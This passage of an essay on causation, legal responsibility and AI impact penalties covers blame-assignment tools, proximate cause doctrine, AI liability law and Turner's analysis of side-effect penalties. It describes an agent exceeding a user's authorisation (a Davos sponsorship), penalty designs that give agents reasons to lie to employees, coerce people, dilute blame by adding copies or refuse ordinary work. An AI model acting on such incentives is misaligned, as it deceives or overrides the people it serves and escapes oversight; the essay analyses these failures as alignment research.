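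In the replay, engineers have to keep the clean-up job from deleting the folder, just as the modified definition holds CD at 0. If they remove the agent's command but let the job run at 03:00, the job will delete the folder anyway and the check will fail. Du and Chen's preemption tests do not seem to pose this difficulty. A simpler method that removes one command at a time made no errors on them, which implies that removing the real cause was enough to prevent the harm.

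When the components are not deterministic, Audita runs many replays with and without the proposed cause. With n runs of each kind and an accepted error rate of α, the measured fall in risk must exceed the margin by 2√(ln(4/α)/(2n)). For a hundred runs of each kind and α = 0.05, the required excess is about 0.30, so confirming a small contribution would take far more runs.

Audita also reports whether each agent broke a duty. Following negligence law, Du and Chen treat this question separately from causation. An agent is culpable only if it broke a duty and helped cause the harm.

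#### Experiments and assumptions

Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. Several solvers passed their answers to an aggregator, and a verifier checked the result. A solver's mistake and the aggregator's failure to do its duty jointly caused 138 of 145 failures. They measured error as the total difference between the reported and correct degrees of responsibility.

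| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.589 |
| Removing one message at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, given the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, not given the correct answers | 0.159 |

*Average error on the mathematics problems, from the experiments of Du and Chen.*

On the smallest language model they tried, the Shapley value did better than Audita, with an error of 0.041 against 0.111.

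Their second test, CulpaBench, simulates robot accidents with structures based on 42 public accident records. Audita's error was zero on all five main structures, which included redundant causes, preemption and omissions. The average error was 0.303 for the judge that read the whole log at once and 0.452 for the Shapley value. In 300 accidents for which nobody was responsible, Audita assigned no blame, but the judges blamed someone every time, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE".

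The correct answers in both tests combine degrees of responsibility with duties, as Audita does. The results therefore show that Audita calculates this combination well, but they give no independent reason to divide responsibility this way. Audita loses its advantage when replay is impossible. A reduced version of Audita named the right agent 40.8% of the time on the fixed logs of Who&When. Du and Chen ran three judges for comparison; two did slightly better, and the third, which read the log step by step, reached 51.1%.

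The guarantees require that engineers can rerun every component exactly, that agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility but did not shift any of it onto others. Computing time roughly doubles with each additional candidate and reaches 62 seconds at 14 candidates, so an exhaustive search over a hundred agents on one server is infeasible.

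#### Making an innocent agent a cause

An agent with a valid key can make another agent a cause without forging anything. Suppose one agent posts a routine status report every night, and a second adopts the rule "delete the folder if the report appears, and otherwise leave it alone". The folder would have survived without the report, as a replay would confirm, so the report is a but-for cause of the loss, with a degree of responsibility of 1.

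Du and Chen staged attacks of this sort in 600 incidents. The innocent agent became a full cause every time, but Audita never classified it as culpable. They prove that an agent can be found in breach only if its own signed messages, or its failure to send a required one, violated a duty registered in advance, so no other agent can supply the evidence against it.

An impact penalty that ignores duties would count the first agent's report against it. If that agent could predict the second agent's rule, it would have a reason to stop reporting.

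This protection leaves some harm without a culprit. An agent can follow every duty and still make an honest mistake. Du and Chen prove that, as long as this can happen, no standard based only on the record can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every wrong output that caused harm. Who is found culpable also depends heavily on who writes the duties. When Du and Chen changed the standard but not the causal facts, the finding changed in 69.8% of cases.

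### Does adding more agents dilute the penalty?

Suppose again that a successful delete command earns an agent 3 and losing the folder carries a penalty of 10. If n agents delete the folder simultaneously, degree of responsibility and the Shapley value both assign each agent 1/n of the penalty, so each scores 3 − 10/n. That is −7 for one agent, −2 for two, about −0.3 for three and 0.5 for four. An agent that would not delete the folder by itself therefore gains by joining three others. The but-for penalty is worse because it drops to zero as soon as a second agent joins.

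The two measures differ in the threshold case:

| Agents on a server that crashes at sixty | Responsibility: each | Responsibility: total | Shapley value: each | Shapley value: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 1/60 | 1 |
| 61 | 1/2 | 30.5 | 1/61 | 1 |
| 100 | 1/41 | 2.4 | 1/100 | 1 |

If all the agents are copies with one owner, a penalty based on degree of responsibility gives the owner an incentive to make the overload worse. Adding forty copies cuts their total responsibility from 60 to 2.4. Under the Shapley value the total stays at 1, so adding copies does not reduce the owner's penalty, though recruiting other people's agents does. The owner can still profit from adding copies if each one earns a reward, because the penalty stays the same.

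Idle agents should make no difference to how an effect is divided. They have no responsibility, and their Shapley value is zero if v reflects what actually happened. A Shapley value based only on outcomes does not meet this requirement, because it gives the agent and ten idle clean-up jobs 1/11 each. An agent penalized according to that value would look for folders with many backup deletions pending, or schedule the deletions itself, to reduce its share.

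An agent's degree of blame falls when it expects other agents to act, even if they never do. The agent that expected nine others to join it had a degree of blame of 0.19, so a penalty of 10 would be reduced to 1.9, which is less than the 3 it earns. In a group of agents that expect one another to misbehave, every agent would receive a low penalty.

Blaming only one agent for an effect excuses every other agent that contributed to it. Under the Who&When definition, two simultaneous deletions have no decisive step. When there is a decisive step, an agent that adds to the damage after another agent's decisive error receives no blame.

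Penalizing every participant for the full loss is the simplest way to prevent dilution, though the penalties then add up to far more than the loss. This may not matter if the agents can foresee and avoid the loss, since none of them is then penalized. It matters more when they cannot, because agents sharing a busy server would have a reason to refuse ordinary work for fear of a crash that any of sixty others might help to cause. A fixed penalty for breaking a duty, such as the duty to stay within a load limit, also does not shrink as more agents join. It spares agents that stayed within their limit, but a hundred such agents can still crash the server together.

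## Proximate cause in law

Dividing an effect among several agents leaves open which effects anyone should answer for. When someone sues over a careless act, courts answer that question in two steps. They first establish *cause in fact*, meaning that the act caused the harm. They then apply a limit on how far liability extends, which lawyers traditionally call *proximate cause*.

*Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* (Abrams, 2023) describes a Texas case in which a defect was a cause in fact of an injury but not a proximate cause. A defective pump caught fire at an industrial plant. After workers had put the fire out, an employee, Sue Allbritton, took a shortcut over a pipe rack still wet from the firefighting and slipped. She sued the pump's manufacturer. She would not have slipped without the defect, but the Texas Supreme Court held that the pump was too remotely connected with her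 injury.

### Cause in fact

The usual test for cause in fact is the but-for test. *Causation in the Law*, Michael Moore's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists the exceptions. If two wrongdoers each did enough to cause the harm, British and American courts hold both liable. If one wrongdoer's act preempted the other's, only the first is liable. By analogy, two agents that delete a folder together would both count as causes, but the clean-up job that ran after the folder was gone would not. These results largely match those of the NESS test.

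Courts are less consistent when one contribution was enough to cause the harm by itself and a smaller one was not. They always hold the larger contributor liable but disagree about the smaller one, such as the company in Halpern's example that added 60 kilograms of pollutant to another company's 100.

When several parties contribute to a harm in breach of a duty, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it, English law may require a claimant to show only that a party "materially contributed to the damage" (Mishcon de Reya, *AI and liability*, 2026). An example is a hundred agents overloading a server that sixty would be enough to crash, provided that each agent breached a duty.

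A person is usually not liable for failing to prevent harm. The exceptions are when the person has a special relationship with the victim, has undertaken to help, or created the danger. A storage agent that let a clean-up job remove a folder would therefore be responsible for the loss only if it had a duty to protect the folder.

### Four limits on liability

In *Re Polemis* (1921), workers carelessly dropped a plank into the hold of a ship they were unloading. The plank struck a spark that lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Nobody could have expected a falling plank to start a fire, but the English Court of Appeal held the firm that chartered the ship liable because the fire was a *direct consequence* of the carelessness.

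*The Wagon Mound* (1961) replaced this rule with a narrower one. A ship had spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, welding at a wharf set the oil alight, and the wharf burned. The ship's operators could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but not that it would burn on water. The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, held that the operators were not liable for the fire, because a careless person is liable only for a *foreseeable kind of harm*. The extent of the harm does not have to be foreseeable. Under the thin-skull rule, someone who injures an unusually fragile person is liable for the whole injury.

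*Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928) limits liability to harm suffered by a *foreseeable victim*. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) recounts how a railroad guard accidentally caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, which injured a distant bystander, Helen Palsgraf. Judge Cardozo wrote for the majority that the railroad owed a duty of care only to people it could foresee endangering, and that Palsgraf was not one of them.

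The most recent of the four limits comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow. Section 29 sets out the *risk standard*, which limits liability to harms "that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious" (legally wrongful). In the Restatement's illustration, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Handing her the gun was careless because she might shoot someone, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe.

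The Supreme Court of Iowa adopted the risk standard in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (Hecht, 2009). A couple had taken apart a trampoline and left the pieces unsecured about 38 feet from a road. Weeks later a storm blew the top onto the road, and a driver swerved to avoid it and crashed. The trial court dismissed the claim because it thought the accident was unforeseeable, but the Supreme Court sent the case back for trial. A court applying the standard has to compare the actual harm with the whole range of harms that could have made the conduct careless.

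### One careless deletion and four harms

Suppose that the company also stores files for its clients. Its rules require the agent to check whether anyone still uses a folder before deleting it, because a client may have no other copy. At 02:00 the agent skips the check and deletes a folder that it would otherwise have left alone. Four harms follow:

- The client pays an architect to redraw the missing drawings.
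- The burst of disk activity makes a faulty drive catch fire, and the fire ruins other equipment that the client keeps in the room.
- A student abroad, who had found the folder through a forgotten public link, loses drawings needed for a thesis.
- The deletion slows the system for an hour, as large deletions always do, and the client's staff cannot work.

All four pass the but-for test. The limits treat them differently:

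| Harm | Direct consequence | Foreseeable kind | Foreseeable victim | Risk standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing costs | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Fire | Liable | Not liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Student's loss | Liable | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Slow system | Liable | Liable | Liable | Not liable |

The fire passes the foreseeable-victim test because that test concerns only who suffers, and careless deletion foreseeably endangers clients. The slow system was also foreseeable, and it passes every test except the last, which it fails because nobody checks folders in order to keep the system fast. The table compares the four ideas and does not predict the result of a lawsuit, since a real court would also apply separate rules to purely financial losses.

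The risk standard also distinguishes between the original effects of the deletion, which the but-for test and the Halpern–Pearl definitions could not do. If the purpose of the company's rule about checking folders is to let it keep serving its clients, the lost contract falls within the risk. The traffic jam does not, because the rule has nothing to do with traffic.

However, the answer depends on how we describe the risk that made skipping the check careless. The fire in the server room falls outside a risk to "clients' files" but may fall within a risk to "clients' property".

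Another problem arises when an act is careless only because of several risks combined. Suppose a check costs 10, and skipping it creates an expected loss of 6 from missing drawings and 6 from missing tax records. Neither risk alone would justify the check, but together they do, so it is unclear which one made the omission careless. Under the Restatement's instruction to consider the whole range of harms, both seem to count. This explains why the omission was careless but leaves open how the risks should be described.

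### Is the second step about causation?

The American legal realists, who wanted to explain what judges do without taking legal formulas at face value, thought that proximate cause was a matter of policy. Judge Andrews took a similar view in his *Palsgraf* dissent, writing that courts stop tracing a series of events at some point for reasons of convenience, public policy and a rough sense of justice. He added: "This is not logic. It is practical politics." *Proximate Cause Explained* (Knobe and Shapiro, 2021) describes the realists as holding that to call someone the proximate cause of a harm is merely to say that the person is legally responsible for it. On this view, being the proximate cause cannot also be a reason for holding the person responsible.

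Some old rules fit this description well. In 1866 a New York court limited a railroad's liability for a spreading fire to the first building that burned, though the fire was no different when it reached the second. No other state kept the rule. The Third Restatement partly adopts the realists' view by renaming the second step "scope of liability", but keeps "proximate cause" in brackets so that readers will recognise the subject.

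In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued against the realists that courts mostly apply distinctions people already use when they say what caused what, such as treating a coincidence as the end of a causal chain. Moore also relies mainly on causation to limit liability, but for a different reason. *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation* (Beebee 2013) explains that Moore thinks the law's causal terms ought to refer to a real relation that does not depend on anyone's mind. He believes this relation comes in degrees, so a remote cause can be a weaker one. He and Heidi Hurd have argued against the risk standard, and *Putting (and Keeping) Proximate Cause in Its Place* (Oberdiek 2024) reports their conclusion that negligence law's proximate cause requirement is neither conceptually nor morally defensible.

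Court decisions give each side some support. A wrongdoer is liable when the victim's rare medical condition makes an injury much worse, but not when a freak storm does so after the wrongful act. The order of events can explain this difference, since the condition already existed when the wrongdoer acted, but foreseeability cannot, since both the condition and the storm are unforeseeable.

On the other hand, courts have a maxim that no harm is too remote if the wrongdoer intended it. Someone who deletes a folder to get a colleague dismissed may be liable for the dismissal, while someone who deletes it carelessly may not be, even if the same events follow. Intention does not strengthen the causal connection, so the rule must have another basis. The second step probably combines causal and moral considerations, which would explain why neither theory fits all the cases.

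Abrams defends a causal reading that does not require causation to weaken with distance. On this reading, proximity is a relation between two causes and an effect. If one person leaves a knife on a desk and another uses it to stab someone, the first person's influence on the injury runs entirely through the second person's act. The stabbing is therefore closer to the injury than leaving the knife was.

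Courts should then trace backwards from the injury, starting with the nearest cause and stopping as soon as they reach people who can fully answer for the harm. Abrams says these people *absorb* the responsibility. If the attacker can answer for a stabbing, the victim has no claim against whoever supplied the knife. If the attacker is legally incompetent, courts continue tracing to the supplier. The length of the chain does not matter, so someone who buries a bomb remains liable when it explodes years later if nobody nearer to the explosion can answer for it.

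The account is less useful when no other wrongdoer comes between a small wrong and a bizarre result. In the storage room example, there is no nearer wrongdoer to hold responsible for the fire, so proximity alone would leave the company liable. Abrams accepts that foreseeability or the risk standard may further limit liability.

### Harm by autonomous agents

Nobody can sue an AI agent, because it is not a legal person. On Abrams's theory, this should mean that an agent cannot bear responsibility, and that a court should trace the harm past it to the people who built, deployed or instructed it. *Legal Causation and AI* (2024) warns that if an AI system could count as an intervening agent, using one would help people avoid liability.

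California has partly closed off that defence. AB 316 became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which the bill added, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A company whose agent deleted a client's folder could not defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen a resulting fire.

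The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, reached a similar position for England and Wales without new legislation, in a statement that does not bind courts. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, and the taskforce published the final version in July 2026. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce considers developers or deployers "highly likely" to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The taskforce also rules out vicarious liability, under which an employer answers for an employee's wrongs, because an AI system does not itself commit legal wrongs.

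Both approaches leave a great deal to foreseeability. Abungu examines how it enters a US negligence case at three stages:

1. **Duty.** A judge decides whether the defendant owed the victim any care. Most states consider foreseeability here, though a few have removed it.
2. **Breach.** A jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, given the risks that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Two equally drunk drivers are equally careless, even if one hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers.
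3. **Proximate cause.** A jury decides whether the actual injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk.

Developers may argue at any of these stages that nobody could have foreseen exactly how an agent would cause harm. Abungu replies that developers should not benefit from this opacity, because they chose to build opaque systems for their better performance. The alternatives Abungu mentions include simple decision trees, which could not do most of what current agents do. In practice, then, developers often have to choose between releasing an opaque agent and releasing none, but the choice is still theirs.

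Abungu proposes that judges accept, at the duty stage, that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Juries would still examine the particular accident at the later stages. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help the client with the missing drawings.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, doubts that broad foreseeability is enough to divide fault between the developer and the user, though it may show that the developer owed some duty. Yao would use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. In one reported incident, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent went beyond the search for access he had authorised and committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs.

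In Yao's classification, the Davos user set the goal and the agent chose the means, so the rules for independent contractors are a guide. When the user controls every step, ordinary rules about defective tools apply. When an agent changes its own intermediate goals without checking with the user, which Yao calls autonomous drift, courts could draw on product liability and on the rules for employees who go off on their own business. The storage agent is hard to classify because an instruction to "free some space" might or might not authorise deleting a client's folder, and a log of the instruction would not resolve that ambiguity.

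*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) uses an agent's workings as evidence about the people behind it. It treats the agent's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. A causal graph connects these to the developers, deployers and users, so that a court can divide culpability among them. If the storage agent had predicted that the client would need the drawings, the prediction would be evidence of foresight. Measuring foresight this way would favour companies whose agents predict badly, unless courts also treated poor prediction as a failure of care.

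### What an impact penalty could borrow

A designer could use any of the four limits to decide which effects to penalize, but each creates its own incentive. If the penalty covers only direct consequences, the agent can avoid it by adding steps between its action and the harm. If it covers only harm to foreseeable victims, the agent has a reason not to find out who uses a folder.

Limiting the penalty to foreseeable kinds of harm seems more promising, and a designer can prevent wilful ignorance by defining these as the kinds a careful agent would have predicted. But this limit works for people partly because they predict so little. It would exclude fewer effects for a more capable agent. An agent that could accurately predict the dismissal and the traffic jam, for example, would be penalized for both.

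Abrams's rule does not transfer easily to penalties either. A court can stop tracing the causes of a harm once someone has fully compensated the victim, because the victim has nothing left to claim. A penalty compensates nobody, so penalizing an agent nearer to the harm is no reason to excuse one further back.

The risk standard does exclude the traffic jam, however well the agent predicts it. Let dᵢ be the size of effect i, and let rᵢ be 1 if the effect results from a risk that made the action wrongful, and 0 otherwise. The penalty is then

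λ · Σᵢ rᵢ · dᵢ

In the earlier example, clearing space earned 5, losing the old folder added a distance of 1, wiping the customer database added 10, and incidental effects added 20. Suppose the company's rules protect only the folder and the database, so the incidental effects don't count. With λ = 1, deleting the folder then scores 5 − 1 = 4 and wiping the database scores 5 − 10 = −5. The agent can do useful work and still has a reason not to wipe the database.

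The difficulty is that someone must first decide which actions are wrongful and why. Designers turned to impact penalties because they could not list everything an agent should leave undisturbed. If they could identify every wrongful action and the risks that make it wrongful, they could put that directly into the reward. If they miss a risk, rᵢ is 0 for the resulting harm, and the agent can cause that harm without penalty.

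The best reply is that a finding of wrongdoing does not require a complete list. Juries in negligence cases apply a general standard of reasonable care rather than a list of careless acts. They weigh how likely and how serious the foreseeable harms were against the precautions available. A designer could similarly use human judgements, or a model trained on them, to determine whether a deletion was careless and which risks made it so. This abandons the aim of measuring impact without any knowledge of human values, but Krakovna had already agreed that impact measures were unlikely to work without some.

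Such judgements would still miss risks that nobody had thought of. To cover them, the designer could keep a small penalty on every other effect:

Σᵢ rᵢ · dᵢ + 0.05 · Σᵢ (1 − rᵢ) · dᵢ

Deleting the folder now scores 5 − 1 − 0.05 · 20 = 3, and wiping the database scores 5 − 10 − 1 = −6. If the agent correctly predicts that deleting the folder would also set off an unlisted disaster with a distance of 200, the score for deleting it falls to 5 − 1 − 0.05 · 220 = −7. The general penalty has to deter only large unlisted effects, so its weight can be low enough to permit ordinary work. But if the incidental effects of an ordinary deletion add up to more than 80, the agent again does better by doing nothing.

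## Human choices between the agent's act and the effect

The remote effects in the storage example all came about through people's decisions. The client chose to leave, the manager chose to dismiss the employee, and the employee stopped driving to work. Lawyers call such a later event an *intervening act* and have long argued about when it relieves the first actor of responsibility. An impact penalty raises the same problem, because much of what a storage agent does has its effect through the people who read its messages.

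### When a later choice ends responsibility

Hart and Honoré argue that if a person brings about harm by a free, deliberate and informed act, that person caused it, and someone who only provided the opportunity did not. Suppose the agent mistakenly gives every employee permission to delete a client's folder, and one of them deletes it out of spite. On this principle the employee, not the agent, caused the loss, even though the folder would have survived without the agent's mistake.

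Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords quashed Kennedy's conviction for manslaughter because Bosque was an informed adult who had decided for himself to inject the drug.

The principle has exceptions. Someone who acts under a threat does not act freely, and someone who acts on a lie is not informed, so whoever made the threat or told the lie remains responsible. If the agent knows that a client uses a folder but tells an employee that nobody does, the employee who deletes it is like a nurse who gives a patient poison that someone else has labelled as medicine. A person may also be responsible for someone else's free act if they had a duty to guard against it. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out and left the door unlocked, and a thief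 took some jewellery. The English Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because he had a duty to take care against thieves.

Section 34 of the Third Restatement reaches many of the same results without giving free choices a special status. It applies the risk standard to both intervening acts and forces of nature. Leaving a door unlocked is careless mainly because a thief might come in, so a theft falls within the risk. If the company restricts permissions partly to stop spiteful deletions, the employee's spite does not free whoever answers for the agent from liability.

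Like the risk standard, Hart and Honoré's principle separates the loss of the folder from the traffic jam. If the manager knew the facts and could have kept the employee on, the dismissal and everything that followed from it were the manager's doing. The lost contract is a less clear case, because Hart and Honoré do not count an act as fully free if someone does it to protect their own interests from a danger the first actor created. A client who urgently needs drawings may have little choice but to go elsewhere.

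### Why causal models do not contain this break

In a structural causal model, a person's decision is one more equation. Let A = 1 if the agent sends an employee a message about a folder, E = 1 if the employee deletes the folder, and L = 1 if the folder is lost. If the employee deletes it only after reading the message, then

E = A  
L = E

Setting A to 0 makes both E and L 0, so the message is a but-for cause of the loss. The equations are the same whether the message is an honest remark, a lie or a threat.

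To apply Hart and Honoré's principle, the modeller would have to mark which variables are human choices and record what each person believed, what else they could have done and how burdensome those alternatives were. The modeller would also have to include any duty to guard against the choice. A rule could then exclude a path that passes through a free, deliberate and informed choice, unless there was such a duty. Beliefs and burdens can have their own variables and equations, but no equation determines how burdensome the alternatives must be before a choice stops being free.

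The modeller must also decide whether another AI agent's action can count as an intervening act. If it can, an agent can again escape the penalty by delegating.

### Clinginess

In 2018 Alexander Turner, who later developed attainable utility preservation, examined what an impact penalty should do about other people's choices. Turner began with a small forest fire in California and a series of ways to be behind it:

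1. Start the fire openly.
2. Deliberately persuade someone to start it.
3. Incite someone to start it without meaning to, though perhaps predictably.
4. Set off a fairly complicated chain of events that convinces someone to start it.
5. Set off a butterfly effect that ends in the fire.

People usually feel less responsible further down the list. Turner suspected this feeling comes from uncertainty about the results of our actions. In every case the fire happens if and only if you act, and someone who knew this in advance would have nobody else to blame.

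An agent that accepts this reasoning has to treat other people's actions as its own side effects. Turner calls an agent *clingy* if it avoids certain effects itself and also stops other people from causing them. The agent that took the sushi off the conveyor belt was clingy. Turner thinks the problem arises partly because the designer modelled people as objects in the environment instead of agents who make choices.

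Turner then looked for a formula that picks out the machine's own effects. The analysis assumes that the machine can identify every relevant agent and predict perfectly what each would do, which no real system can. Let h be the human's way of behaving and m the machine's plan, and let effects(h, m) be the set of everything that results, immediately or later. Write m₀ for doing nothing. The simplest version, which Turner calls the naive counterfactual, penalizes

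effects(h, m) − effects(h, m₀)

where the minus sign removes any effect that also appears in the second set. This works if the machine makes one choice and nobody responds to it. But suppose that the storage agent truthfully reports that the disk is nearly full, and an employee who reads the report deletes a folder. If the agent had done nothing, there would have been no report and no deletion, so the agent pays for the employee's decision.

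The next version grants people their actual reaction. Write h|m for what the human does after seeing the machine follow plan m. The penalty then covers

effects(h|m, m) − effects(h|m, m₀)

In the second set, the agent does nothing, but the employee behaves as if the report had arrived. The employee deletes the folder in both cases, so the comparison doesn't count the deletion as an effect of the agent's act.

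This version fails when the machine's action makes the human's action possible. Suppose the machine pushes a vase within a person's reach, and the person decides to break it. If the machine had done nothing, the person could not have broken the vase, even by acting as if it were within reach. The vase survives in the second set, so the machine is again penalized for the person's decision.

Turner's final version goes through the plan one step at a time, comparing what follows if the machine takes that step and then stops with what follows if it stops one step earlier. To separate the machine's effects from the human's, the comparison has to leave out the human's later choices. The machine is then penalized for moving the vase but not for its breaking.

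Simulating only part of a plan can show effects that the full plan would not cause. If the plan is to push a vase off a table and then catch it, a simulation that stops after the push shows a broken vase. Turner therefore keeps only the effects that also occur, at the same time, when the machine carries out the whole plan. The number of simulations grows with the length of the plan, but not with the number of people.

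Requiring an exact match also means that an agent cannot escape a penalty just because similar damage was going to happen anyway. A machine that destroys a city shortly before an asteroid would have is still penalized, because the asteroid would not have caused the same damage at the same moment, in the same way and to the same objects. Likewise, an agent that deletes a folder an hour before a clean-up job would have deleted it is still penalized.

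### Control or manipulation

The final version removes the agent's motive to restrain people but gives it a motive to use them, because an agent that is never penalized for what people do can get them to do its harmful work. Turner writes that the agent can threaten a person with something terrible if it cannot tamper with them directly, and can use more direct forms of coercion if it can.

A small calculation shows both motives. Suppose that the agent receives a reward of 0.5 for a truthful report on disk space, and that the employee will respond by deleting a folder, whose loss carries a penalty of 1. The agent can prevent this by locking the folder, which carries a penalty of 0.2. If the agent is penalized for what people do in response, reporting alone scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, while reporting and locking the folder scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the agent locks the folder. If it is not penalized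 for their responses, reporting alone scores 0.5, and it has no reason to lock the folder.

Suppose the agent earns 0.5 for freeing space and can free it by falsely telling the employee that the folder is obsolete. The lie scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 if the agent is penalized for the effects of human reactions, and 0.5 if it isn't.

In the discussion of Turner's analysis, someone raised a more serious version of the first problem. They suggested that an AI asked to develop a cure for cancer, and penalized under the naive counterfactual, might keep the cure secret because people would use it to cure patients, which would create side effects. Turner agreed that this could happen, though he expected worse failures to be more likely. He also pointed out that "doing nothing" is an odd baseline for an advanced AI, since if it did nothing, people would probably conclude that the design had failed and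 build another one.

Krakovna liked the step-by-step comparison and suggested extending it from humans to anything in the environment that reacts to the agent. But she thought the motive to work through people was potentially very bad. She was also less sure than Turner that penalizing the agent for human reactions would lead it to control people, because freezing them in place would itself be a very large effect. The penalty might instead encourage the agent to avoid undue influence. Turner replied that he did not know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong motive to offset what it had done.

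The calculation with the locked folder suggests that both are partly right. A penalty of 0.2 was too small to deter the agent from locking the folder, but if the penalty were above 0.5, the agent would do better by not reporting at all. Not reporting is less intrusive, although the employee never learns that the disk is nearly full.

Krakovna also raised the problem of delayed effects. Turner answered that his simulations run indefinitely, but admitted that this requires a great deal of prediction. Krakovna doubted that a general list of permitted changes could replace such predictions. Putting a vase on a conveyor belt is harmless in a vase factory, where the belt carries it to the next stage of production, but not where the belt ends in a drop.

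### Measuring how much passes through other people

A designer who wants something between these two extremes first needs to know how much of an effect passes through other people's responses. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, define a measure of this. It compares what happened with what would have happened if one agent had acted differently, but lets the difference travel only through chosen agents:

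*agent-specific effect* = the probability of the outcome if the first action stays as it was, the chosen agents act as they would have if it had been different, and all other agents act as they really did, minus the probability of the outcome as things really happened

Suppose that the storage agent labels a folder "obsolete" and removes its backup. An employee then deletes the folder, and it is gone for good. The alternative is that the agent leaves the label and the backup alone. Without the label, there is a 0.7 chance that the employee would have kept the folder. Even if the employee had deleted it, the backup would have saved it. The calculation uses three imagined or actual courses of events:

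- With the alternative action, the folder certainly survives, so the probability is 1.
- As things happened, the folder is lost, so the probability is 0.
- With the backup gone but the employee acting as if there had been no label, the folder survives with probability 0.7.

The total effect of the alternative is 1 − 0 = 1, and the employee-specific effect is 0.7 − 0 = 0.7.

The simplest way to measure the rest would be to keep the employee's actual deletion fixed and restore the backup. The folder then survives, which gives an effect of 1. Added to 0.7, this makes 1.7, more than the total, because keeping the backup and changing the employee's mind could each have saved the folder. In their later work on decomposing effects, Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this double counting by changing the agents' responses first and then asking how much the rest of the world adds:

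total effect = effect through the agents' responses + further effect through the state of the world

Here that is 1 = 0.7 + 0.3, where 0.3 is the chance that the employee would have deleted the folder even without the label. In that case, only the backup could have saved it.

#### Experiments with a simulated clinic

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested agent-specific effects in a simulation of sepsis treatment. An AI recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician can accept it or choose another. Both are trained programs, and the researchers can vary how much the clinician trusts the AI. The researchers collected cases in which treatment failed and identified 9,197 alternative actions, by either the AI or the clinician, that would have had at least an 80% chance of changing the outcome.

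Much of the benefit of a different AI recommendation often came from the clinician's response to it. Even when the clinician's trust in the AI was fairly high (0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1), close to 40% of the AI's selected alternatives had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. A different recommendation might therefore have helped mainly because the clinician would have reacted differently, not because the recommended treatment was better. The clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose, reaching zero when the clinician always followed the AI. An older measure, which follows selected paths through a causal graph, still attributed some of the effect to the clinician at that point, even though the clinician was no longer deciding anything.

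Nobody can observe the alternative course of events, so the estimates depend on an assumption about chance. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the hidden random factor behind each variable moves it through its possible values in one fixed order. In a second simulation, where they knew the right answers, assuming the wrong order could make the estimates much worse, while small errors about the agents' behaviour had little effect. The sepsis results changed little under five other randomly chosen orders.

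In one failed treatment, the clinician followed the AI's advice at step 10, when overriding it would have given the patient an 82% chance of success. In the decomposition, about 37.4 of those 82 percentage points came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and about 44.6 from the change in the patient's condition. The Shapley value then divided the 37.4 points between the two, with the larger part going to the AI's later responses. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who could not have been expected to predict those responses should bear 73.5% of the blame instead of all of it.

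Across 8,728 alternative actions, the sum of the clinician-specific and AI-specific effects could differ from the combined effect by up to 95%, an error that the Shapley value avoids.

Another experiment shows a risk in basing a penalty on these scores. A language model planned a delivery task and gave instructions to two simulated workers. When the experimenters made one worker pick up a different object, the planner changed its instructions and the worker delivered the object somewhere else. The planner's score was zero, because its instructions changed the world only through the worker. The score is a reasonable description of who carried the effect, but a penalty based on it could miss an agent that manipulates employees, since that agent also changes the world only through their actions.

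#### A partial penalty for human reactions

With such measurements, the designer could give effects that pass through people a weight *w* between 0 and 1. In the storage example, a truthful report would then score 0.5 − *w*, compared with 0.3 for reporting and locking the folder, so the agent has a reason to lock the folder unless *w* is at most 0.2. The lie also scores 0.5 − *w*, so the agent gains from lying unless *w* is at least 0.5, and no weight meets both conditions.

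The report and the lie both lead to the same effect through the employee's deletion, so a weight that treats them differently has to depend on the kind of influence involved, as Hart and Honoré's principle does.

### Two chatbot lawsuits

Two American lawsuits test how far a company is responsible for what people do after talking to its chatbot.

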